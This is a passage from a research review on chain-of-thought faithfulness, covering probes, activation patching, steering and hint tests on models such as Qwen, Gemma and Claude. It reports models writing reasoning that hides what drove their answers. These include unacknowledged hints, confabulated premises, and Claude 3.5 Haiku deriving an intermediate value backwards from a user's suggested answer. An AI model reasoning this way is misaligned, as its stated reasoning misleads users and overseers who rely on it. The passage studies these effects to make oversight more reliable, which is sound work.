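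The last test checks whether the model uses the value. It takes the part of the hidden state that represents the value, removes any overlap with the copied digits, and replaces what remains with the same part from another problem. If the model uses the value, the output should change accordingly. Replacing a random part of the same size serves as a baseline. In Ouro-1.4B, replacing the part for $a + b$ changed the digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for the random part, so it remains unresolved whether the model uses the sum.

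An earlier version of the operation test failed to detect a value that the model was about to write, so Shalev Merin replaced it. The new version passed this check on two pretrained models, but in small transformers it also detected the value at positions where nothing used it. A positive result on the operation test is therefore evidence that a value is present, but only the replacement test bears on whether the model uses it.

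### Readable but unused

A two-step recall task shows the difference most clearly. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To name the capital, the model needs to identify the country, but it never writes the country's name.

| Position | Country readable | Answer changes when the country is replaced | Answer changes when the whole state is replaced |
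|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the city's name | 94–96% from layer 8 | 79% | 85% |
| Last token of the prompt | 92–100% from layer 12 | 0% | 0% |

The replacements covered layers 8, 12 and 16. At the city's name, they mostly made the model give the other country's capital. At the end of the prompt, the country was just as readable, but replacing it had no effect, and replacing everything else in the state had no effect either. A researcher who looked only at the last token would read the country accurately where the model doesn't use it and miss that the model uses it at the city's name. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein raised this objection to decoding the brain.

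Dalton found something similar in long addition. Simple probes at the end of the question predicted whether a column would receive a carry with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. Dalton then moved the hidden state along the probe's direction, from the typical value for one case to the typical value for the other. This did not raise the probability of the answer implied by the opposite carry any more than equally large moves in unrelated directions did. Dalton changed only one token and one layer at a time, so the model may still use carry information spread across several tokens or layers.

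Probes for the digits of the sum itself did no better than guessing the most common digit. Yet two versions of the model got 98% and 99% right when Dalton asked for an immediate answer to 100 two- and four-digit additions. The models may have computed the sums after the end of the question, while writing the answers. Still, a late onset from these probes would be very weak evidence of when the model could solve the problem.

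Models can use information that several readouts miss. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf that tested 72 combinations of task and model. In 5 of them, steering changed the output even though the logit lens, a trained version of it, and a small neural network had all failed to decode the answer.

### The chained equations again

Shalev Merin also applied these tests to the claim by Kudo and colleagues that models compute intermediate results only while writing the chain of thought. In a problem such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, an ordinary probe on Qwen2.5-7B recovered the value of B before the chain began 64% of the time, somewhat more often than in the published study. The hidden states also combined the two digits in B's equation in a way that copying alone could not explain. Both results hint that the model has a value for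 B before it starts writing the chain.

The operation test was inconclusive because the states favoured the difference between the two digits even in addition problems. For the test of use, Shalev Merin had the model write a short chain, such as "B = 5, A = 6", and replaced parts of the hidden state at the end of B's equation.

| Part replaced | Written B changes to match |
|---|---|
| Whole state | 96% |
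| Copied digit only | 96% |
| B, including its overlap with the copied digit | 30% |
| B, without that overlap | 2% |

Nearly all of the 30% came from the copied digit, so it is little evidence that the model uses an early value of B. This strengthens the suspicion that the patching experiment in the 2024 version of Kudo and colleagues' paper transferred a digit from the question rather than a finished sum. This leaves a discrepancy, because replacing the state at the end of B's equation in the original, longer chain didn't change the written B in any of 40 pairs, while the 2024 experiment changed the answer every time. The 2024 experiment, however, also replaced the punctuation after the digit.

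A cleaner test is possible when the model answers without a chain. The problems A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2 and A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1 both have the answer 6, but B is 5 in the first and 4 in the second. If the model carries forward a separate value for B, then inserting the second problem's states into the first should produce 1 + 4 = 5, which is the answer to neither problem. Shalev Merin replaced the states at all five tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer, at every layer. The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when the replacement was at the digit that differed. The model apparently goes back to the digits rather than carrying forward a computed value of B.

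That test can't detect a finished answer, because both problems have the same answer. When the answers differed, the replacement made the model give the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, and most of that effect came from the "=" just before the answer. So the model may carry the answer forward weakly, or only begin to form it at the "=".

These results fit Kudo and colleagues' conclusion, but only for direct answers to simple problems in one of their nine models. When the model writes a chain, the tests can't establish whether it holds B before it starts writing. The inconclusive operation test isn't evidence against the model holding B early, because the same pattern appeared three tokens before the model wrote a value that it certainly computed.

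### What survives of the early answers

Goodfire's finding of early answers on multiple-choice questions partly holds up. Han and colleagues chose positions where a wrong candidate was about to appear, but they note that in the multiple-choice studies the model rarely writes the answer's letter before its conclusion. Using a similar probe on Qwen3-8B, they found the final answer before the text mentioned any option, which supports Goodfire's finding. Goodfire also found early answers with forced answering, which doesn't depend on a trained probe.

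Some attempts to find early answers failed. In the distilled R1 model, a probe given only the latest 64 tokens recovered the letter of the final answer 29.4% of the time a quarter of the way through the reasoning, barely above its baseline of 26.7%, although it reached 91.5% at the end. Another probe found no clear sign of the answer at the end of the question, even though it could detect a planted signal at one-tenth strength. Han and colleagues don't think either result contradicts Goodfire's, because Goodfire used larger models and a probe that could use the whole text so far.

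The inference that a readable answer is also a settled one is harder to defend. In Qwen3-8B, on questions where the comparison was possible, the final-answer probe was right 73.1% of the time before the text first mentioned the eventual answer and 90.0% afterwards. The early readings predict the answer well, but they don't show that the model had committed to it. Forced answering doesn't show commitment either, and Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained on forced answers can inherit the method's biases.

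## Whether an early answer drives what follows

To test whether an early answer affects the final one, researchers change the early answer inside the model and check whether the final answer changes too. Most of these interventions have some effect, but some alter the model's internal state so much that it is unclear what the model would have done without them.

### Steering the answer before the reasoning starts

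Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models (two Gemma 2 and three Qwen 2.5) in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, which has also appeared as *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from some clues, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

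The researchers looked for the answer at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the chain. They averaged the hidden states for training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

The probe scores a new question by how closely its hidden state aligns with $w$. It is built from little more than two averages, so it can't do much reasoning itself. The researchers varied which option was A and which was B, so $w$ can't simply represent the letter A or B.

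The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B. For the last two columns, the researchers took 50 questions per task that the model had answered correctly. They replaced the model's chain with either three dots or a similar chain that pointed to the wrong answer.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Answer changes with dots | Answer changes with misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
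| Anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 2% | 70% |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% | 20% | 38% |

Probes recover the early answer least well on logical deduction, where the chain of thought helps most. This was true for all five models and is consistent with the effect of depth in the timing studies.

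The anachronism row is the most informative. The probe predicts the final answer almost perfectly, and the model hardly ever needs the chain, yet a misleading chain changes 70% of its answers. So the model has an answer before it starts writing but gives it up when the text argues against it. In the other four models, misleading chains changed 52% to 78% of answers on this task. Even an AUC of 0.999 therefore doesn't establish commitment. (The 52% for dots on the sport questions is probably an artefact. The model got 77.8% right when asked to answer directly, so the dots themselves must have confused it.)

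Cox and colleagues then steered the models. At every token after the prompt, they changed the hidden state at the probe's best layer to

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \alpha w,$$

where a positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They took questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the wrong answer, at strengths from 2 to 20. This flipped more than half of the answers.

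That figure means little alone, since a model that could no longer reason and was guessing between two options would also flip half of its answers. As a baseline, the researchers pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to $w$, and the flip rate did level off at about 50%. Pushing along $w$ worked better than random pushes for every model and task. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random pushes disturbed these larger models less. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the questions used for the random pushes included some the model had got wrong.

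### Unsupported conclusions and invented premises

When steering produced a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check whether the steered model's written reasoning contained false premises and whether the conclusion followed from that reasoning.

The first is non-entailment, where the premises are true but don't support the conclusion. In one example, limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, and Gemma 2 2B had to judge whether the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was plausible. Under steering, it repeated that limes were the cheapest and then answered that the statement was implausible.

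The second is confabulation, where the model invents a premise that supports the wrong answer. In a question about a golf tournament, Mya finished below Ada and Mel finished above her, and the model had to judge whether Ada finished first. When steered towards "yes", Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote that Mel finishing above Ada meant that Ada finished above Mel. From there it correctly reasoned that Ada came first. (The word has a different meaning in the benchmark study by Li, Yang and colleagues, whose confabulated steps need not contain anything false.)

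The two kinds suggest that an early answer can affect the final one in different ways. In the limes example, the push seems to have affected the final answer directly rather than through the text. In the golf example, the push changed the text, which may then have led the model to its conclusion.

Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is also evidence against a general breakdown in reasoning, because the model has to pick a falsehood that fits the answer. The golf example supports them, since the model reversed the one clue that conflicted with the answer. But in a random sample of 200 of the judged traces, 47 only invented premises, 40 only drew an unsupported conclusion, and 108 did both. GPT-5-mini judged the other five sound, presumably by mistake. Traces with both faults also became more common as steering grew stronger. That looks like a breakdown, so the coherent cases are the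 better evidence.

### What the model does without steering

Cox and colleagues steer the model at every token it writes, including the answer, so the steering may bias the final choice between "yes" and "no" directly, without changing any earlier decision. They acknowledge this and don't claim to have edited a mechanism that commits the model to an answer. A cleaner test would stop steering before the model begins its final sentence.

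The size of the push is a bigger problem. Since $w$ is the difference between the two averages, $\alpha = 1$ moves the average "no" state at the colon to the average "yes" state. The golf example used an $\alpha$ of 2 and the limes example one of −12. If the states that lead to "no" lie around 0 along this direction and those that lead to "yes" lie around 1, a push of 12 moves the model far beyond anything it would reach by itself. Its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it uses a value of 1.

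Adding a signal also tests only whether it can change the answer. To test whether the model normally relies on the signal, researchers would have to remove the part of the hidden state along $w$ and see whether the answer stays the same.

The meaning of $w$ is also uncertain. When Cox and colleagues passed it through the output layer, the top tokens included "impossible" for anachronisms and "wrong" for logical deduction. They conclude that the probes pick up general concepts, such as implausibility, rather than a stored answer. If so, steering may change how the model assesses the question, and the written reasoning could faithfully reflect that changed assessment.

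The method worked much less well on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend more on their chains of thought. That would fit Scalena and colleagues' finding that this model often settled on its answer around the middle of its reasoning.

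Models sometimes give answers that don't follow from their own reasoning, even without steering. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes cases where the prompt contains no hint and the reasoning is often sound, but the model gives an answer it had settled on before reasoning. The paper calls its evidence from hidden states preliminary.

### Scoring the effect of each written step

If an early answer determines the final answer, changing the written steps should make little difference. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured each step's effect by slightly changing its numbers and making the model answer immediately afterwards.

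A step can matter in two ways. The model may need it in addition to the earlier steps, or it may provide a backup, such as a check that would give the right answer if the earlier steps were wrong. Altering only the backup changes nothing, because the model can still use the earlier steps. The researchers therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered as well. The True-Thinking Score of step $s$ is

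$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|P_{11} - P_{10}| + |P_{01} - P_{00}|\big),$$

where $P$ is the probability of the answer the model gives after its full, unaltered chain. The first subscript is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and the second does the same for step $s$.

Suppose a model solves the pen problem and then writes a check, "9 × 3 = 27 and 27 + 15 = 42, so 9 is right." The probabilities below are invented.

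| Model | Earlier steps | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the check | Intact | 0.960 | 0.950 | 0.010 |
| Uses the check | Altered | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| Ignores the check | Intact | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the check | Altered | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.004 |

The check scores 0.305 in the first model and 0.003 in the second. If the earlier steps had been left intact, it would have looked almost useless in both.

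Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's. In a distilled R1 model's solutions to AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Decorative and influential steps were mixed throughout the reasoning. Self-checks could also be decorative. In a blog post, Zhao and colleagues reported that about 12% of self-checks were decorative for a Qwen 2.5 model and about 21% for a Nemotron model.

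These shares probably overstate how much of the text has no effect on the models' answers, because the score measures only a step's immediate effect. If a model has to answer right after "7 × 6 = 42" and can't do the remaining sums in its layers, it will give 9 a low probability whether the text has 42 or 45. The step would then count as decorative even though all the later steps build on it. This may be why later steps scored higher on average, and why intermediate calculations made up most of the decorative steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some causal routes.

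They also found that Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but quickly lost accuracy when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. This shows that the model could do without the low-scoring steps once the others were there, though it may still have needed the low-scoring steps to write the others.

Retraining avoids this problem because the model has to write the shorter reasoning itself. After training on 300 pruned solutions, Nemotron3-Nano-30B still scored 88% on MATH, and its average reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of one third (the paper says 66%). At least a third of the text was therefore unnecessary for this model on these problems, although the training may also have taught it to do more of the computation in its layers.

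### Steering whether the model uses a step

Zhao and colleagues also looked for an internal signal of whether a model uses a step. They subtracted the average hidden state of decorative steps from that of high-scoring ones, which gave a direction $v$, and tested it in two ways:

- In the engagement test, the model answers correctly despite an altered step. The researchers add $v$ to that step's tokens and count how often the answer becomes wrong, as it might if the model started using the altered numbers.
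- In the disengagement test, an altered step has misled the model. They subtract $v$ and count how often the right answer returns.

The table shows the results on MATH, with random vectors of the same length for comparison. Each figure is for whichever layer worked best.

| Model family | Engagement, random | Engagement, $v$ | Disengagement, random | Disengagement, $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 2.0% | 49.8% | 30.2% | 69.2% |
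| Llama 3.1 | 5.0% | 14.0% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Nemotron | 21.5% | 59.5% | 44.6% | 56.3% |

The disengagement results are weaker than they seem. Any damage to an altered step can stop it from misleading the model, and in Llama, random vectors restored the right answer almost as often as $v$ did. The engagement results are clearly better than the baseline, at least for Qwen and Nemotron. But the test counts any wrong answer, so it doesn't show that the model adopted the particular numbers in the altered step.

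A third experiment is more convincing. It used cases where altered earlier steps had led the model to a wrong answer despite its own correct check. Adding $v$ to the check restored the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. Damage to the check is very unlikely to explain this, because the check contained the correct numbers. Steering along $v$ also increased the model's attention to the steered tokens by 193% on average, so the direction seems to affect how much the model uses a step.

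### Replacing a step with a known alternative

An intervention is stronger evidence if researchers can predict the exact answer it should produce. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used patching this way. Their models looked up chains of two to six facts about invented words. For example, if the bim of Tarl is Grun and the dop of Grun is Velk, then the dop of the bim of Tarl is Velk.

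The researchers ran the model again with one fact changed, so that the bim of Tarl was Sorv. In the original run, they then replaced the hidden states at the tokens where the model had written "Grun" with those from the written "Sorv" in the new run. The original prompt also gave the dop of Sorv, say Mank, so if the model relies on its written step, its answer should change from Velk to Mank.

Patching layer 8 in Qwen3-4B changed the answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for patching a random position. Patching the original fact in the prompt gave 83%, roughly the most this method could achieve. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less, especially in long chains. Its rate of predicted answers fell from 68.4% for two facts to 29.7% for six.

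This looks very different from the results of Zhao and colleagues, partly because the tasks differ. Each lookup depends on the one before it and the model writes no checks, whereas solutions to benchmark problems contain a lot of repetition. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also let the model continue to its final answer, so they could detect effects that passed through later steps. Kudo and colleagues had found an even stronger effect of the text in their patching experiment on chained equations.

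Editing the written word itself changed the answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness, but patching may instead understate it. Patching only layer 8 leaves "Grun" in the lower layers, where later tokens can still attend to it.

Patching the step no longer had any effect by layer 20 of 36, presumably because the relevant information had already passed to later tokens in lower layers. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports the same limit in an artificial task, where swapping hidden states redirected the model only in early enough layers. A patch that has no effect in a late layer is therefore not evidence that the model does not use the step.

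### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some experimental models reason without writing out their steps. Coconut feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. CODI does something similar, but learns by imitating the hidden states of a version that writes out its steps. Researchers can therefore study the order of internal steps without interference from written text.

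Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on a calculation with known intermediate values:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

For the inputs 7, 6 and 3, the intermediate value $s_2$ is 43. The answer is 43 × 3 + 1 = 130, which is 30 modulo 50.

The model had six hidden steps, and the researchers could read $s_2$ at all of them with the logit lens. To find out which steps mattered, they changed the second input, which changed $s_2$ and made the answer wrong, then restored the hidden state from the correct run at one position at a time. Restoring it at the token just before the hidden steps recovered up to 100% of the answers. Recovery was about 80% at the first step, about 70% at the second, and zero at the later ones.

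Another experiment by Liang and Pan suggests that the model does use the later copies of $s_2$. When they let the answer token access only one hidden step, any one of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The model seems to keep several usable copies. Restoring an early copy also corrects the later ones, which the model computes from it, but restoring a late copy leaves the earlier ones wrong. A patch at one position can therefore have no effect even if the model can use the value there.

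With three calculations, both intermediate values became readable. With four or more, usually only the last one or two did, even in chains of 31. Liang and Pan attribute this to the information each calculation destroys. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so the model can often discard earlier values. When they used a prime modulus such as 41, no step destroyed any information. Accuracy then fell sharply, and the last intermediate value was no longer readable.

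In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared when the answer becomes readable with which steps the model needs. They trained Coconut and CODI models with six hidden steps. They tested readability by stopping the model after each step and having it answer, then tested which steps were needed by replacing one step's vector with zeros and letting the rest run.

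On CommonsenseQA, models reached a correct answer within the first few steps for most of the questions they could solve. On GSM8K, correct answers to more questions kept appearing up to the last step. But the steps that mattered most when zeroed were often in the middle. Li, Bai and colleagues conclude that a model may have an answer available early and still need later steps to stabilise it. Their readability measure counts a question as solved from the first correct answer, even if the model gives a wrong one after the next step, so it measures when a correct answer first appears rather than when the model settles on it.

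On yes-or-no questions, two readouts gave different results for when the model committed to an answer. The probability of each answer in a fixed template strongly favoured one side from the start, but a separate prompt that decoded each hidden vector showed support for both answers until the last step. Using the first readout alone would have dated commitment too early.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

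The studies so far changed one thing and observed the result. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic instead traced chains of influence inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, built from units called features that respond to recognisable concepts. For a given output token, they then graphed which features had influenced which others.

To solve one problem, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, the 0.8 depended on the 4 in the user's hint and on the coming multiplication by 5. The model had divided 4 by 5 to find the intermediate value it needed.

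The model therefore got 0.8 from 4, even though the text derives 4 from 0.8. Timing might easily have missed this, because the 0.8 could become readable just before the model writes it, as it would if the model were really calculating 4 from 0.8.

Two interventions supported the graph. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning consistently arrived at the new suggestion. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can work out, changing the suggestion did not change the root it calculated.

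The same project found a case where an early result shaped the text without making it misleading. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that led naturally to "habit", which confirmed that the early activity was part of a plan for the line.

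The graphs are incomplete, so the model may have done other calculations that they don't show. They also don't explain why the model attended to the hint. The researchers chose examples where they had a clear idea of what they would find, so the results show that backward reasoning happens but not how often.

### From a lead to a cause

An intervention can show that one result depends on another, which timing alone cannot. The best evidence comes from replacing a hidden state with one from an ordinary run of the same model and correctly predicting the new answer, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did for written steps. If the answer simply becomes wrong, the intervention may only have damaged the model.

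Researchers can reduce that risk by making smaller changes. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) rotated an early hidden vector towards a chosen answer without changing the vector's length. This flipped 21.5% of answers and raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 0.85 on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 in probability. Keeping the length fixed avoids an abnormally long or short vector, but the new direction could still be one that the model never produces.

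A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. The model may have other copies of the information, as in the CODI experiments, or the researchers may have changed the wrong thing. *SCIT* (2026) points out that the effect of a hidden reasoning step could travel through the hidden state or through the stored vectors that later tokens attend to. Han and colleagues' failed steering and the replacements by Shalev Merin that left the answer unchanged are therefore weak evidence that an early value has no effect.

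None of these studies checks question by question whether a longer lead goes with a stronger effect. A test could take the early "yes" signal from one question and insert it into a similar question at its natural size, only at the last token before the chain. The model would then write its reasoning and answer without further interference. If early answers drive the outcome, the insertion should change the final answer most often on questions where the lead is long and the readout stable. If it works equally well on questions with no lead, the length of a lead is a poor measure of how much the early answer matters.

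## How timing results compare with text-based faithfulness tests

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from tests that don't use hidden states. Researchers change the question or the chain of thought and check whether the final answer changes, or whether the text mentions what influenced the answer. They often report the results as rates of unfaithful or post hoc reasoning, but many of these tests reveal little about when the model's answer became fixed.

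### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed tests that researchers still use. They tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model from Anthropic on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged only four sentences.

- In the truncation test, they cut the chain after each sentence and had the model answer. This is the same procedure as forced answering in the timing studies.
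- In the mistake test, another model put an error into one sentence, and the original model then wrote the rest of the chain again.
- In the filler test, they replaced the chain with a row of dots.

They summarised the first two tests by the area over the curve (AOC), which is roughly how often cutting or corrupting the chain changed the answer, averaged over the places where they altered it. The table shows five of the eight question sets.

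| Questions | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistake | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer no matter how little of the chain of thought it was given, while on algebra the answer often changed. On seven of the eight question sets, writing a chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems with several numbers, the chain made less difference for larger models and easier problems. These results agree with the timing studies, in which answers can be read early if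 the model can reach them without writing.

Lanham and colleagues inferred that a chain is post hoc if the model has stopped updating its answer. Neither truncation nor forced answering can establish that a chain is post hoc. Lanham and colleagues also caution that post hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post hoc.

The mistake test more directly tests whether the answer was fixed, but the model may still use the text and keep its answer by correcting the error, as in the pen problem. The answer can also change for reasons other than the mistake. The model generated its words partly at random, so a rewritten ending could reach a new answer even if the earlier sentences contained no error. This may be one reason the AOC was higher for mistakes than for truncation on all eight sets. Rewriting the ending without inserting a mistake would have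 given a baseline.

Adding filler dots never improved accuracy, so extra computation alone didn't explain why chains of thought helped this model. That test measures what the model can do without written steps. A model that can answer from the question alone may still rely on its steps when it writes them, as when two routes to the answer run side by side.

### Hints that the model doesn't mention

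In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased the prompt instead of changing the chain of thought. According to Lanham and colleagues, the prompt contained worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons without mentioning the bias.

Yanda Chen and colleagues extended this approach to reasoning models in 2025. They put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which ran a similar test on 12 open models.

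Young gave each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought contained an acknowledgment of depending on the hint. The share that did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

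A second method of classification searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining chains to a panel of three other models. The two methods gave quite different results. (The sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to the top of the list, isn't in the table because it contained no text to acknowledge.)

| Hint | Disclosed, Claude as judge | Disclosed, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
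| A Stanford professor favours the option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The option appears in a hidden-looking answer tag | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects the option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the option from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor hint, the phrase search found disclosure in nearly every chain, but Claude judged that only about half admitted the answer depended on the hint. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, is also almost twice the earlier 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader criterion, and the model may have been updated. Disclosure rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

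Another weakness of the design is that each model answered each question only once without a hint. Even an irrelevant change to a prompt can change a model's answer, so some of the undisclosed hints may not have caused the switch.

### An omitted cause is not an order of events

Suppose a model answers A to a question but switches to B when the question includes a remark that a professor favours B, and its chain of thought never mentions the professor. The model may have chosen B before writing anything and then written reasons for it. Or the remark may have made it consider B first and give more weight to the evidence for B, so that it settled on B only in its last sentence. The text could be the same in both cases and would omit the remark's influence in both, but the reasoning is post hoc only in the first.

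Disclosure doesn't date the answer either. A model could choose B immediately, write four sentences of science and then add that the professor agrees.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated two ways in which an unmentioned hint can affect the answer. Let $x$ be the question without the hint and $c$ the chain the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question and chain with the hint. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted option, then

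$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c),$$

averaged over questions. Suppose option B has a probability of 0.10 with no hint. Adding the professor to the question but keeping the old chain raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Removing the professor and inserting the chain that the model wrote under his influence raises it to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35 (all three probabilities are invented).

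With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the chains carried part of the hint's influence and weren't purely post hoc. That doesn't follow, because a chain written entirely after the fact would also raise the probability of B if it ended with "so the answer is B".

Their filler test is better evidence about timing. They took chains that hadn't mentioned an influential hint and replaced them with three dots, leaving the hint in the question. A model that had chosen the hinted option before writing should still have given it. In many settings more than 20% of answers changed, reaching 60% for Llama 3.2 3B when black squares marked the hinted option. In two larger models, up to 72% changed with the black squares but almost none with the answer tag, apart from one model on one set of questions.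 Some of these changes may be artefacts, because dots can confuse a model. Still, the contrast makes sense because the model can copy the answer directly from the tag but has to infer what the squares mean.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that when a model doesn't mention a hint, its explanation is often just incomplete, because it may mention the hint if it tries again. Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, but if the attempts were independent, this would require only about a 13% chance on each one. The other two models stayed below 50%, and repeated attempts hardly helped with the tag and the squares.

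Finally, they used the logit lens to look for the hint inside the models. In chains that contained no hint words, it sometimes ranked words such as "professor" among its top five, especially near the word "answer", after "however" and at the start of numbered steps. The hint therefore left traces well after the question ended. But a trace of the hint isn't an early reading of the answer, and the model may not use it.

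### When the text already states the answer

A test on a finished chain can give misleading results because the chain usually states the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models complete solutions to GSM8K problems, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24." He corrupted one third of a solution at a time by changing numbers and operations, then asked the model for the answer. He repeated the test on solutions without the final line. The table shows accuracy for Qwen 2.5-3B.

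| Part corrupted | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

When the chain of thought includes the line that states the answer, the last third seems to be the only part that matters. Without that line, corrupting the last third does 4 points of damage instead of 76, and the middle third matters most, so the first version of the test had mainly located the answer line.

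Garcia also tested whether the model followed the steps or the answer line when the two conflicted. The model got 95% of the problems right when the steps were wrong but the last line was right, and 40% when the steps were right but the last line was wrong. In the second case, it copied the wrong answer 56% of the time. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it appeared at the end of the chain, but only 2% of the time when the same answer appeared in a header above the question.

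The effect was weaker in larger models. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 followed the wrong line in 30% of cases and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%, although the newer Qwen3-14B still did so in 48%. The effect may be negligible in the leading models of late 2026, but none of these studies tested that.

Garcia presents a rerun of the 2023 procedure used by Lanham and colleagues and finds that removing the answer line overturns their conclusion. Unlike the 2023 tests, however, the rerun leaves the rest of the solution in place. In the 2023 tests, truncation removes the answer line, and the mistake test has the model write a new one. Lanham and colleagues also noted that chains nearly always state their answer near the end, so their paraphrasing test reworded only the opening sentences. Still, the 2023 truncation curves would rise at the last sentence even for a model that only reads the answer there.

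The problem applies more directly to the donor-corruption test of Li and colleagues, which left the text after the replaced step unchanged, so the models may have read the answer from a later sentence.

To study what happens while a model writes, Garcia had two models write their own solutions to 200 problems, then truncated each solution after every step and asked for the answer each time.

| Steps written | Correct, Qwen 2.5-3B | Correct, Qwen 2.5-7B |
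|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 14% | 8% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% |
| 4 | 24% | 16% |
| All | 56% | 49% |

Only 3.5% of the answers that the smaller model eventually got right were available after the first step, and 4.1% for the larger one, which is about four problems in each case. So a small model can depend on its steps while writing them but ignore them when it reads them back. A corruption test on the finished text measures how the model uses the steps when reading, and researchers who use it to infer how the model used them while writing will misjudge which steps mattered.

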